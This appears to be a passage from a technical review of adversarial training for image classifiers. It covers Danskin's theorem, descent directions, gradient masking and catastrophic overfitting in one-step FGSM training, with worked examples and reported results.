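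März (2023), in *Robust Optimization for Adversarial Deep Learning*, measured how well the parameter gradients align on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. März used the results to explain why training with gradient-based attacks succeeds without the guarantees of Danskin's theorem. In that explanation, adversarial training works as data augmentation, so the perturbed images are useful even if none of them is the worst case.

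Attacks in ordinary use stop short of the maximum. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, ran two of the attacks in AutoAttack far beyond their default number of steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and 85 images from a subset of ImageNet. The default limit usually stopped the search too early. The number of steps needed varied from image to image, and even 500 steps on CIFAR-10 could be too few. Liang and colleagues warn that a parameter gradient can be misleading if the attack's solution is substantially suboptimal. Attacks used in training take far fewer steps than these.

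The original results show signs of the same thing. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 50.0% under the 7-step attack used in training and 45.8% under 20 steps. For MNIST, accuracy fell from 93.2% under a single 40-step run to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. So the training attack regularly missed adversarial examples, yet neither network's accuracy collapsed. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the theorem does not strictly apply, because training does not solve the inner problem exactly, but that adversarial training seems to produce robust models in practice.

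Training can therefore ignore the attacker's response if the attack finds a near-exact maximum, but experience suggests that a near-exact maximum isn't necessary. The theorem doesn't establish how inexact an attack can be before training goes wrong. It also can't predict when FGSM training will collapse, or explain why some runs at the same budget don't.

### Two maximisers and a mistaken corollary

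The theorem gives a gradient only when the maximiser is unique. But Mądry and colleagues stated in a corollary that if $\delta$ is any maximiser, and the parameter gradient there is not zero, then a small step against that gradient lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the corollary.

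The mistake is in the last line of the proof. Let $u$ be the parameter gradient at the chosen maximiser. Danskin's formula takes a maximum over all maximisers, so moving the parameters along $u$ raises the worst-case loss at a rate of at least $u \cdot u > 0$. It does not follow that moving along $-u$ lowers the loss. That inference holds for a differentiable function, but where maximisers tie, the rate of change in one direction does not determine the rate in the opposite direction. Cevher (2023), in the lecture *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, illustrates this with $\max_{|\delta| \le 1} \theta\delta = |\theta|$. At $\theta = 0$ every $\delta$ is a maximiser. Choosing $\delta = 1$ gives a gradient of 1 and so a step to the left, but $|\theta|$ rises in both directions.

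At zero, $|\theta|$ is already at its minimum, so in that example no step could have helped. With two parameters, training can go wrong even where a good step exists. Suppose that two perturbations, A and B, both attain the maximum, with parameter gradients

$$u_A = (1, 0), \qquad u_B = (-2, 1).$$

If the attack returns A, training steps along $(-1, 0)$. The loss at A changes at a rate of $(-1,0)\cdot(1,0) = -1$, but the loss at B changes at a rate of $(-1,0)\cdot(-2,1) = +2$. The worst-case loss is the larger of the two, so it rises at a rate of 2. Lowering the learning rate does not prevent this close to the tie, where these slopes hold. If the attack returns B instead, training steps along $(2, -1)$, which lowers the loss at B but raises the loss at A, again at a rate of 2.

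A step along $(-1, -3)$ lowers both:

$$(-1,-3)\cdot(1,0) = -1, \qquad (-1,-3)\cdot(-2,1) = 2 - 3 = -1.$$

So a perfect attack, which always returns an exact maximiser, can still give a training step that makes the model less robust.

Exact ties are too rare to matter for parameters picked at random, but training moves towards them because it lowers the highest loss until some other perturbation becomes equally bad. The most robust parameter value in the toy loss of the previous section was at such a tie. Near-ties cause trouble too. If A's loss exceeds B's by $c$, a step of length $t$ along $(-1,0)$ lowers A's loss by $t$ and raises B's by $2t$, so the worst-case loss rises whenever $t$ is more than $c/2$.

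Many perturbations of an image are probably nearly tied for the maximum loss. In slides for a later talk, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher stresses that optimised perturbations for the same image are typically not unique. Mądry and colleagues had taken the similar losses across their own runs as a reason to trust PGD. Such losses suggest that PGD rarely misses a much higher one, but also that near-ties are common.

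### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues proposed a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction or DDi, that takes the other maximisers into account. It computes several adversarial examples, takes the parameter gradient at each, and looks for one direction that lowers all their losses together. The steepest such direction comes from the weighted average of the gradients that has the smallest length. For A and B the weights are 0.7 and 0.3:

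$$0.7\,(1,0) + 0.3\,(-2,1) = (0.1,\, 0.3).$$

Stepping against this average means moving along $(-1,-3)$, the direction that lowered both losses above. A plain average doesn't work here because it gives $(-0.5, 0.5)$, and stepping against that raises the loss at A.

In CIFAR-10 experiments on the networks that the theory covers, which have smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation, DDi gained robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values using the averages of the current batch of images. Most practical image classifiers use it along with ReLU units, and Latorre and colleagues admit that PGD training still performs better on those classifiers, which "current theory is unable to explain". Cevher, a co-author, told students in the 2023 lecture that the lack of a descent direction does not seem to matter in practice.

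The example with A and B suggests one reason. Suppose training keeps using a single maximiser, whichever is currently worse, and subtracts $t$ times its gradient at each step. Starting at the tie with A, the worst-case loss first rises by $2t$. The attack then returns B, training corrects the step, and the two alternate unevenly. After ten steps, seven of them against A's gradient and three against B's, the parameters have moved by

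$$-7t\,(1,0) - 3t\,(-2,1) = (-t,\, -3t),$$

and the worst-case loss is $t$ lower than at the start. Ordinary training has moved in DDi's direction, with DDi's weights, by making a series of individually bad steps. It is slow and jagged, but it needs only one adversarial example at a time. A real network with millions of parameters and thousands of images may behave differently, and this doesn't explain why PGD training should do better than DDi.

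Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, also used DDi to train text classifiers on film reviews. Under an attack that swaps words, accuracy was 56.5%, against 17.8% for ordinary training. But as an unwelcome side effect, the DDi model gave its predicted class an average probability of 99.97%, and probabilities this extreme made it hard for the attack to identify which swaps were helping.

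Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to a step in DDi that normalises the gradient. Adding only that step to ordinary training raised accuracy under the same attack to 47.2%. When they rescaled the models' outputs to make the probabilities less extreme, most of the apparent robustness disappeared. This was gradient masking caused by how the trainer updated the parameters, without any one-step attack. The finding concerns text models and word swaps, so it does not show that the CIFAR-10 gains were false.

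### Kinks, stability and generalisation

In optimisation, a function is smooth if its gradient changes by no more than a constant $\beta$ times the distance that the parameters move. Even if the loss is smooth at every fixed perturbation, the worst-case loss is generally not smooth, because it has kinks at ties. In the example above, the gradient of the worst-case loss switches between $(1,0)$ and $(-2,1)$, a change of length 3.2, however short the step across the tie.

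Since 2021, several theorists have asked whether these kinks make robustness generalise poorly from training images to new ones. They mostly use uniform stability, which measures how much the loss on any one example can change if the trainer replaces a single training image. A stable method can't depend heavily on any one image, so its performance on training images is a good guide to its performance on new ones.

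A kink can harm stability by separating two training runs whose data differ in only one image. Suppose their parameters are almost equal but fall on opposite sides of the tie between A and B. With a learning rate of 0.01, one run moves by $-0.01\,(1,0)$ and the other by $-0.01\,(-2,1)$, which puts them about 0.032 apart after a single step, no matter how close they were before. If the loss were smooth, a step would multiply their distance by at most $1 + 0.01\beta$, so a tiny difference would stay tiny for much longer.

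The classic stability guarantee for ordinary training assumes a smooth loss. For $n$ training examples and $T$ steps of stochastic gradient descent, it bounds the instability by a multiple of $T^q/n$, with $q$ between 0 and 1, so more data lowers the bound. *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) points out that this argument fails for the worst-case loss, and that stochastic gradient descent may not be uniformly stable on non-smooth losses even when they are convex.

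Theorists have found weaker properties that the worst-case loss still has. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) treats this loss as approximately smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance between two parameter vectors, plus a constant $\eta$ that covers the sudden switches at ties. The paper uses this property to derive bounds for stochastic gradient descent. The 2024 paper instead uses weak convexity, which means that adding a large enough multiple of the squared length of the parameter vector makes the loss convex. The worst-case loss is weakly convex because taking a maximum of smooth functions can create kinks that point downwards, as in $|\theta|$, but not upwards. The paper uses weak convexity to design training algorithms that are uniformly stable.

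Both papers aim to explain robust overfitting, the gradual decline in accuracy under attack. According to the 2024 paper, the bounds agree with what researchers see in practice. But losing a guarantee of good generalisation does not prove that generalisation will be bad, and robust overfitting has at least one competing explanation.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, blame the objective that attacker and trainer share. The usual loss depends only on the probability of the correct label. In an example from Cevher's lecture, one perturbation of a dog picture makes the model assign probability 0.49 to dog and 0.51 to cat, so it misclassifies the picture. Another makes it assign 0.26 to dog and at most 0.25 to each of three other classes, so the classification is still correct. The second perturbation has nearly twice the loss,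 so an attack that maximises the loss perfectly will produce it and fail to fool the model.

Robey and colleagues therefore let the attacker maximise the gap between a wrong class's score and the correct one's, while the trainer still minimises the usual loss. In Cevher's figures for CIFAR-10, a PGD-trained network's accuracy under 40-step PGD fell from 45.9% at its best point in training to 39.5% at the end. With the new attack objective, it fell from 45.2% to 45.0%. This attack also jumps between perturbations, yet accuracy barely fell, so kinks alone are unlikely to explain robust overfitting.

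Danskin's theorem justifies ignoring the attacker's response only if the attacker and trainer use the same loss. In that case, the loss has zero slope at the attack's maximum with respect to any pixel that is free to move, so the response term vanishes. Training also worked with different losses, even though the slope of the training loss at that point is generally not zero and the theorem no longer justifies ignoring the response.

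Stability theory explains less about masking. It concerns the gap between the worst-case loss on training images and that on new ones, whereas masking is a gap between the loss that an attack finds and the worst-case loss on the same image. PGD training has to deal with the same kinks as any other method that tries to minimise the worst-case loss, yet the PGD-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues did not collapse.

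## The view that one-step attacks reward a sharply curved loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) argue in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that the objective of one-step training leads to gradient masking. A model can reach a low loss on one-step examples either by becoming robust or by having a loss that bends so sharply near the training images that a single gradient sends the attack the wrong way. The argument does not depend on the sign function, because the problem would affect any attack that relies on one gradient taken at the original image.

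### Two ways to reach a low training loss

FGSM training minimises the average of $L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}, y)$, where $\delta_{\text{FGSM}}$ depends on $\theta$. Tramèr and colleagues argued that, for a flexible enough family of models, this objective has at least two very different global minima. One is a robust model, for which

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\approx\; \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; 0 .$$

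The other, which they call degenerate, is a model for which

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) .$$

The training loss is low for both the robust and the degenerate model, so minimising it does not favour the robust one. It may even favour the degenerate model, since in Gomes's comparison the collapsed model was far more accurate on FGSM examples than the FGSM-trained model that had not collapsed.

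FGSM uses the model's own gradient, so the model's parameters also determine how strong the attack is. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective without doing what the designer intended.

The loss doesn't need to change much for this to happen. Suppose that the loss along a single pixel is $1.1 + \delta$ and the budget is 1. The slope is $+1$, so FGSM moves the pixel to $+1$, where the loss is 2.1. Now add a small ripple:

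$$\ell(\delta) = 1.1 + \delta - 0.06\,\sin(50\,\delta).$$

The ripple never changes the loss by more than 0.06, but the slope at $\delta = 0$ is now $1 - 0.06 \times 50 = -2$. FGSM moves the pixel to $-1$, where the loss is about 0.08, while the worst-case loss is still about 2.1. The input gradient has doubled in size, so a check for vanishing gradients would not detect the problem.

### Measurements on ImageNet

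Tramèr and colleagues looked for the degenerate minimum in an Inception v3 image classifier that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had trained on ImageNet. The training attack was Step-LL, a variant of FGSM that takes one signed step towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The largest budget was 16/256.

The paper's main measurement was the approximation ratio, which is the loss that the one-step attack reaches divided by the loss that a strong iterative attack reaches, averaged over 1,000 test images. The paper says that the attack "gets within 19% of the optimum loss", which must mean that it reaches 19% of that loss, not that it falls 19% short, because the ratio fell during adversarial training and the paper treats this as a deterioration.

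| Inception v3 | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation ratio | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity of one-step and multi-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average size of the input gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

A cosine similarity of 1 means two perturbations point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. After adversarial training, the one-step attack therefore pointed in a direction almost unrelated to the stronger attack's. The gradient had grown, so the loss was not merely flat near the images. Plots of the loss around individual images showed sharp curvature close to the image and a different overall trend further out.

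The starting value of 19% is already low, so the loss of an ordinary ImageNet classifier is evidently far from linear at this budget, although Tramèr and colleagues considered 19% good enough for training. The iterative attack may miss the true maximum, in which case the real ratios are even lower.

On MNIST, the ratio for FGSM fell in all four architectures tested, and to 0% in two of them. It remained highest, at 16%, in a fully connected network whose loss stayed close to linear.

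Transfer attacks show that the adversarial examples still existed. The table gives the percentage of test images that each model misclassified, with no attack or under Step-LL at 16/256. For the last column, the attacker computed the examples on Inception v4, a separate network with ordinary training.

| Model under attack | No attack | Examples from its own gradients | Examples from Inception v4 |
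|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 43.8 |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0 | 26.6 | 36.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 38.0 |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8 | 21.4 | 31.0 |

An attacker with full access to an ordinary model does much better than one without it. Against both adversarially trained models, the attacker without access does better, which is hard to explain unless the models' gradients are misleading. Adversarial training did provide some real protection, since it reduced Inception v3's error on the transferred examples from 43.8% to 36.3%.

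Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network were also weaker against other models. Inception v4 misclassified 39.2% of the examples computed on the ordinary Inception v3, but only 31.1% of those computed on the adversarially trained one. If training had only made the network resistant to perturbations computed on it, those perturbations should have stayed about as effective against other models.

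### A random step before the gradient

If the misleading curvature is close to the original image, an attacker can avoid it by moving away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues' attack R+FGSM spends part of the budget, $\alpha$, on a random step and the rest on an FGSM step:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(z), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)),$$

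where $z$ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution. They set $\alpha = \varepsilon/2$. The attack needs only one gradient computation, the same as FGSM.

The toy loss used earlier for the sign function, $L = \theta x + x^2 + 0.5x^3$, shows why this helps. At $\theta = -0.1$ the slope at the original input $x = 0$ is $-0.1$, so gradient ascent from there moves left and ends at $-1$, where the loss is 0.6. At $x = 0.2$ the slope is

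$$-0.1 + 2(0.2) + 1.5(0.2)^2 = 0.36,$$

so ascent from 0.2 moves right and ends at $+1$, where the loss is 1.4. The slope changes direction at about $x = 0.05$. An attacker who starts from a random point in the range therefore finds the worst perturbation almost half the time, while one who starts from the original input never does.

On ImageNet, adding the random step to Step-LL raised the error rate of the adversarially trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without a random step reached only 58.3%, so a random direction was a better first step than the gradient for this network. The gradient was the better first step for the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, where two gradient steps gave 41.6% and the random step gave 37.5%. The random step also strengthened the attack on ordinary models, so their losses seem rather rough near the images too.

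Training on R+FGSM examples doesn't solve the problem. An MNIST network trained this way classified over 90% of R+FGSM examples correctly, but only 18% of examples from 20-step PGD. The random step in R+FGSM escapes curvature that developed during training against a different attack. When the network trains on R+FGSM itself, the parameters being trained also determine how strong that attack is.

### Ensemble adversarial training

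Tramèr and colleagues proposed computing some of the adversarial training examples on other networks, so that the model being trained could not weaken them by curving its own loss. In ensemble adversarial training, half the images in each batch are adversarial, and they are computed on either the current model or one of several pre-trained networks whose parameters stay fixed. Examples from the pre-trained networks should still be reasonably strong against the current model, because adversarial examples often transfer between networks.

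The next table shows error rates for Inception v3. The last column gives the highest error across five kinds of attack transferred from networks not used in training.

| Training | No attack | Own one-step attack | Strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| One-step adversarial | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Ensemble, two other networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Ensemble, three other networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |

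The approximation ratio recovered to 13% with two other networks and to 18% with three, close to the ordinary model's 19%. This is good evidence that control over the attack had caused much of the masking.

But the models weren't robust to an attacker with full access. Iterative attacks and the one-step attack with a random start fooled them about as often as they fooled the network trained only on its own examples. A perturbation from another network does not depend on $\theta$, so its derivative with respect to $\theta$ is zero everywhere, and training loses nothing by treating it as a constant. It also doesn't adapt to the model in training, so it may be far from the worst case for that model. Preventing masking and producing robustness are therefore separate problems.

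One of the ensemble-trained networks came first among 70 submissions in the first round of a 2017 defence competition, which used transfer attacks. In a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reported that a later transfer attack had cut the accuracy of their most robust ImageNet model to 22%, and that multi-step adversarial training had superseded their method.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2019) suggest in *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* that multi-step training may have its own degenerate minimum, where the loss is too flat near the images rather than too curved. Their attack averages gradients over random points around the current one, and cut the accuracy of a PGD-trained MNIST network from 92.8% to 0%. However, this test limited the overall length of the perturbation, whereas the network had trained against a limit on each pixel. Under the training limit,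 accuracy was 91.3% against their attack and 92.5% against PGD. The result is a reason for caution about other kinds of perturbation, but hardly evidence that PGD training masks gradients within the limit used in training. Li and colleagues did not see the effect on CIFAR-10.

### Random starts in training

Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, compared the losses that FGSM and PGD attacks reached on CIFAR-10 early and late in FGSM training. Early on, the losses were similar and the loss surface had no sharp curvature. Late in training, PGD reached a much higher loss than FGSM, and the surface had become sharply curved. Neither change occurred in PGD training.

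R+FGSM suggests an obvious remedy, which is to use a random start in training. Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, combined one with a step towards the most likely wrong class, and reported that this prevented masking in one-step training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made the idea popular with a simpler recipe:

$$\delta = \Pi\big(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y))\big),$$

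where $\eta$ is a random point in the box, with every pixel drawn evenly from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, and $\Pi$ clips the result to the budget. They trained networks for $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and tested them with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

| Start of the training attack | Step size | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8/255 | 86.02 | 42.37 |
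| Random point | 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| Random point | 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| Random point | 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| 7-step PGD training | – | 82.46 | 50.69 |

Wong and colleagues described the method as just as effective as PGD training. This claim holds against the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported, but not against Wong and colleagues' own PGD run, which used the same modern training schedule as their one-step runs. The one-step runs were still much faster, taking about 12 minutes compared with 69 for the PGD run.

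They also measured robustness on MNIST with integer programming, which does not use gradients, so masking cannot inflate the results. For small networks, this method can determine exactly whether any perturbation within the budget changes the label. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it verified 96.8% of test images for a network trained with the random start and 96.7% for one trained with PGD. One-step training that uses the sign function can therefore produce real robustness, at least on an easy task.

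### Why a random start helps, and where it fails

Wong and colleagues thought that the random start helped by varying the perturbations. FGSM moves every pixel by exactly $\pm\varepsilon$, and they suggested that the network becomes robust only at those values. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by changing PGD training so that every final perturbation moved each pixel by exactly $\pm\varepsilon$. Accuracy under attack was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so smaller changes were evidently not necessary.

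Their own explanation was that clipping makes the perturbation shorter. With a random start and step size $\alpha$, the average squared change per pixel is

$$-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3},$$

while for plain FGSM it is $\varepsilon^2$. For $\alpha = 1.25\varepsilon$, the step size that Wong and colleagues recommended, the formula gives $0.79\varepsilon^2$, which corresponds to a typical change of $0.89\varepsilon$, or about 7/255. The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the squared length of the perturbation, so it falls by about a fifth. For $\alpha = 2\varepsilon$ the formula gives exactly $\varepsilon^2$. Every pixel then ends up at the limit again, and this is the setting at which Wong and colleagues' training collapsed.

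If length is what matters, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness should do as well as FGSM with a random start, and it did. With training stopped before any collapse, accuracy was 45.4%, against 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% for FGSM with the full step. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) also found no collapse with a step of 4/255. However, training with a shorter step covers only a smaller box.

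The random start also stops working at larger budgets. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs, it raised the largest budget at which one-step training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%.

### Gradient alignment

FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly if the input gradient is the same everywhere in the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured how much the gradient's direction changes between an image and a random point nearby:

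$$\text{gradient alignment} = \mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\big].$$

The average is over images and over random points $x + \eta$ in the box. The alignment is 1 for a linear loss and close to 0 if the two gradients are typically perpendicular.

During FGSM training at 8/255, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, around the 23rd. In the same epoch, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0% and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the FGSM loss. These changes closely match what Tramèr and colleagues' account predicts, but they happened together, so the timing alone doesn't show which caused which.

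Andriushchenko and Flammarion found better evidence of cause in a tiny network with one convolutional layer of four filters, which also collapsed. One filter had turned into a Laplace filter, an edge detector that strongly amplifies small random noise, and its weights kept growing. Setting this filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify such filters in deep networks.

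Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the FGSM loss:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}, y) + \lambda\,\big(1 - \text{gradient alignment}\big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. It prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget tested, up to 32/255. Computing it requires differentiating the input gradients with respect to the parameters, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training.

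GradAlign is relevant to the dispute over the sign function because it can prevent the collapse without restoring the missing derivative. Its penalty makes the parameter updates depend on how the input gradients change with the parameters, but the perturbation still comes from the sign of the gradient, and training still treats it as a constant.

### More noise and no clipping

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found a cheaper remedy, N-FGSM. It treats the noise as a change to the training image, not as part of the attack:

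$$x_{\text{aug}} = x + \eta, \qquad x' = x_{\text{aug}} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_{\text{aug}}, y)).$$

Each entry of $\eta$ is between $-2\varepsilon$ and $2\varepsilon$ by default, and nothing clips the result, so a pixel can end up as far as $3\varepsilon$ from its original value. The next table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies under AutoAttack, with the same budget for training and testing.

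| Training | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66.0 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 65.7 | 54.0 | 44.1 | 28.7 | 18.4 |
| N-FGSM | 66.1 | 53.9 | 44.4 | 30.5 | 19.0 |

N-FGSM matched GradAlign with a third of the compute. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, so masking is unlikely to explain these results.

The result counts against the idea that shorter perturbations prevent the collapse. If the noise has little effect on the gradient's sign, the average squared change per pixel in N-FGSM is about $(2\varepsilon)^2/3 + \varepsilon^2 = 2.3\varepsilon^2$, more than twice that of FGSM. But a longer perturbation isn't enough by itself, because FGSM with a larger step and no noise still collapsed. Larger steps need more noise. With noise of up to $\varepsilon$, a step of $1.25\varepsilon$ gave 49.7% accuracy at 8/255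 and a step of $1.5\varepsilon$ gave 0%.

De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise smooths the loss surface, and their plots of that surface support this. The account of the degenerate minimum offers a simple explanation. If the attack always takes its gradient at the original image, a bend at that one point is enough to mislead it. With noise, the gradient comes from a different point each time, so the loss would have to mislead the attack over a wide region. This is also consistent with an older MNIST result from Tramèr and colleagues, who found that removing random input pixels during training kept the approximation ratio at 8%, compared with 1% for the same network trained without pixel removal.

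None of these remedies worked everywhere with its default settings:

- On a wider network, N-FGSM needed twice the default noise for CIFAR-10 at 16/255. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it needed a smaller step at 10/255 and 12/255.
- GradAlign's penalty needed a new strength for every budget. On the wider network, de Jorge and colleagues found no competitive setting for SVHN at 6/255 or above.
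- Training with 10-step PGD remained more robust than N-FGSM, by a margin that grew with the budget, although its attack cost ten times as much.

Two-step PGD training also collapsed at larger perturbation budgets. A second gradient step makes it harder for training to produce a model whose gradients misdirect the attack, but does not prevent it.

De Jorge and colleagues also saw the collapse when the budget limited the overall length of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel. Under that limit, the best step for a linear loss follows the gradient itself, without taking its sign. The perturbations had to be much longer than researchers normally test, but the collapse can occur without the sign function.

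### How training reaches the bad minimum

Tramèr and colleagues showed that a masked model can have a low training loss, but this does not explain how gradient descent finds such a model. A training step treats the perturbation as fixed and lowers the loss at the perturbed image, so it has no term that favours weight changes that would make the next attack harmless.

In the ripple example, let the height of the ripple be a parameter $a$, which was 0.06 above. The slope at the original input is $1 - 50a$, so FGSM changes direction at $a = 0.02$. The FGSM loss is

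$$\begin{cases} 2.1 + 0.26a & \text{if } a < 0.02,\\ 0.1 - 0.26a & \text{if } a > 0.02. \end{cases}$$

Starting from $a = 0.01$, gradient descent makes the ripple smaller and so moves away from the degenerate minimum, even though the loss would drop by about 2 just beyond 0.02. If something else pushes $a$ past 0.02, gradient descent makes the ripple larger and keeps the model masked, so the degenerate minimum is stable here.

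Real networks also start training with high alignment. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured an alignment of 0.85 in an untrained ResNet-18, the type of network in their CIFAR-10 experiments, and proved that it is at least 0.5 in very wide networks with one convolutional layer and random weights. FGSM is therefore fairly accurate when training begins, and in their run it stayed accurate for more than 20 epochs.

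Knowing that a bad minimum exists also isn't enough to predict which runs will end there. In de Jorge and colleagues' experiments, FGSM training collapsed at 8/255 but not at 6/255, although a flexible network could presumably mask its gradients at either budget. With VGG-16, an older type of network, it collapsed at 10/255 but not at 8/255. On ImageNet at 6/255, de Jorge and colleagues saw plain FGSM training collapse while training with a random start did not, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion had seen the reverse. A full explanation needs some process that makes the loss more curved during training, even though no single training step is meant to mislead the attack.

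## The views that the model learns the attack's pattern or drifts unnoticed

Researchers have proposed two further kinds of explanation for the collapse. The first is that an attack computed with the correct label may leave a trace of that label in the image, and the model can learn to classify the image by that trace instead of by its content. The second is that the weights may drift out of the robust region because the training loss hardly changes along the way.

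### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet classifier on FGSM examples and found that it classified new FGSM examples more accurately than the original images. For comparison, they trained and tested a second network with Step-LL, the one-step attack that moves towards the least likely class and so does not use the correct label. The table gives the percentage of images each network classified correctly.

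| Attack in training and testing | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| Step-LL | 77.3 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 72.0 |

They called the effect label leaking. A label has leaked if the model classifies an image correctly after an attack that used the true label, but misclassifies it after an attack that did not. They thought a one-step attack changes the image in a simple, predictable way that depends on the label, and the network learns to recognise the change. The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, which they believed produce more varied perturbations. The MNIST network from the 2014 FGSM paper also leaked labels, but on only 79 of 10,000 test images, too few to notice among the errors that the attack caused.

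Kurakin and colleagues also trained on a variant of FGSM that uses the model's predicted label instead of the true one. Accuracy under ordinary FGSM at 16/255 was 40.0%, compared with 83.2% after training on ordinary FGSM and 36.7% without adversarial training. For a given model, the two attacks are identical on every image it classifies correctly, so the difference in results must start with the images it misclassifies. On those, the variant's perturbation depends on the predicted label and reveals nothing about the true one. But it also pushes the image away from the wrong class, which may make the image too easy to be useful in training.

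Label leaking and gradient masking are different problems. Keeping the true label out of the attack removes the inflated score but doesn't make the model robust. The Step-LL network in the table shows no sign of leaking, yet a similar network's accuracy fell to 1.5% under an iterative version of Step-LL at 16/255, barely above the 0.7% of a network with ordinary training. The misleading gradients that Tramèr and colleagues measured on ImageNet also came from Step-LL training.

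Leaking can also appear when the training attack never uses the true label. In *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with Step-LL. The network correctly classified 92.3% of the original images and 95.2% of FGSM examples at 16/255, but only 9.2% of examples from an iterative attack at 4/255.

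Their explanation is again the shape of the loss. In a smaller network, they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient at the FGSM image. For steps between about 1/255 and 3/255, the correlation was slightly negative, so going further in the original direction lowered the loss. An attack that overshoots in this way can raise accuracy even if the perturbation contains no information about the label. The objection isn't conclusive, because with only ten classes the least likely class may depend a good deal on the correct one, and the Step-LL perturbation would then contain some information about the label.

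### Perturbations that carry a label

He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, devised a more direct test. They gave each image a random label and computed the FGSM perturbation for that label:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{\text{random}})).$$

They then counted how often the model gave $x'$ the random label. On CIFAR-10, a random label matches the model's prediction 10% of the time, and a working attack should push the figure below that because it raises the loss for the label it is given. If the collapse had only made the attack harmless, the model would still classify $x'$ as the original object, and the figure would stay near 10%.

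After the collapse, the figure rose above 90% for a ResNet-18 trained at 16/255. The network was classifying by the perturbation rather than the photograph, even though training had only paired perturbations with correct labels. He and colleagues call this self-fitting, because the label information in the perturbation comes from the network's own gradient.

This result is hard to explain by a misdirected attack alone, but it involves curvature. The FGSM step starts in a direction that raises the loss for the random label and ends where that loss is low, so the loss must bend in between. He et al. saw the bend when they increased the step size gradually. Small steps made the model less likely to choose the label, and steps close to $\varepsilon$ made it more likely. A readable signal therefore implies a curved loss, though the loss can also curve without one.

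At the usual budget of 8/255, the figure peaked at only about 40%, and it rose gradually as training continued after the collapse. He et al. argue that self-fitting could be a primary cause, but this timing fits at least as well with a network that first disables the attack and then learns to use what remains.

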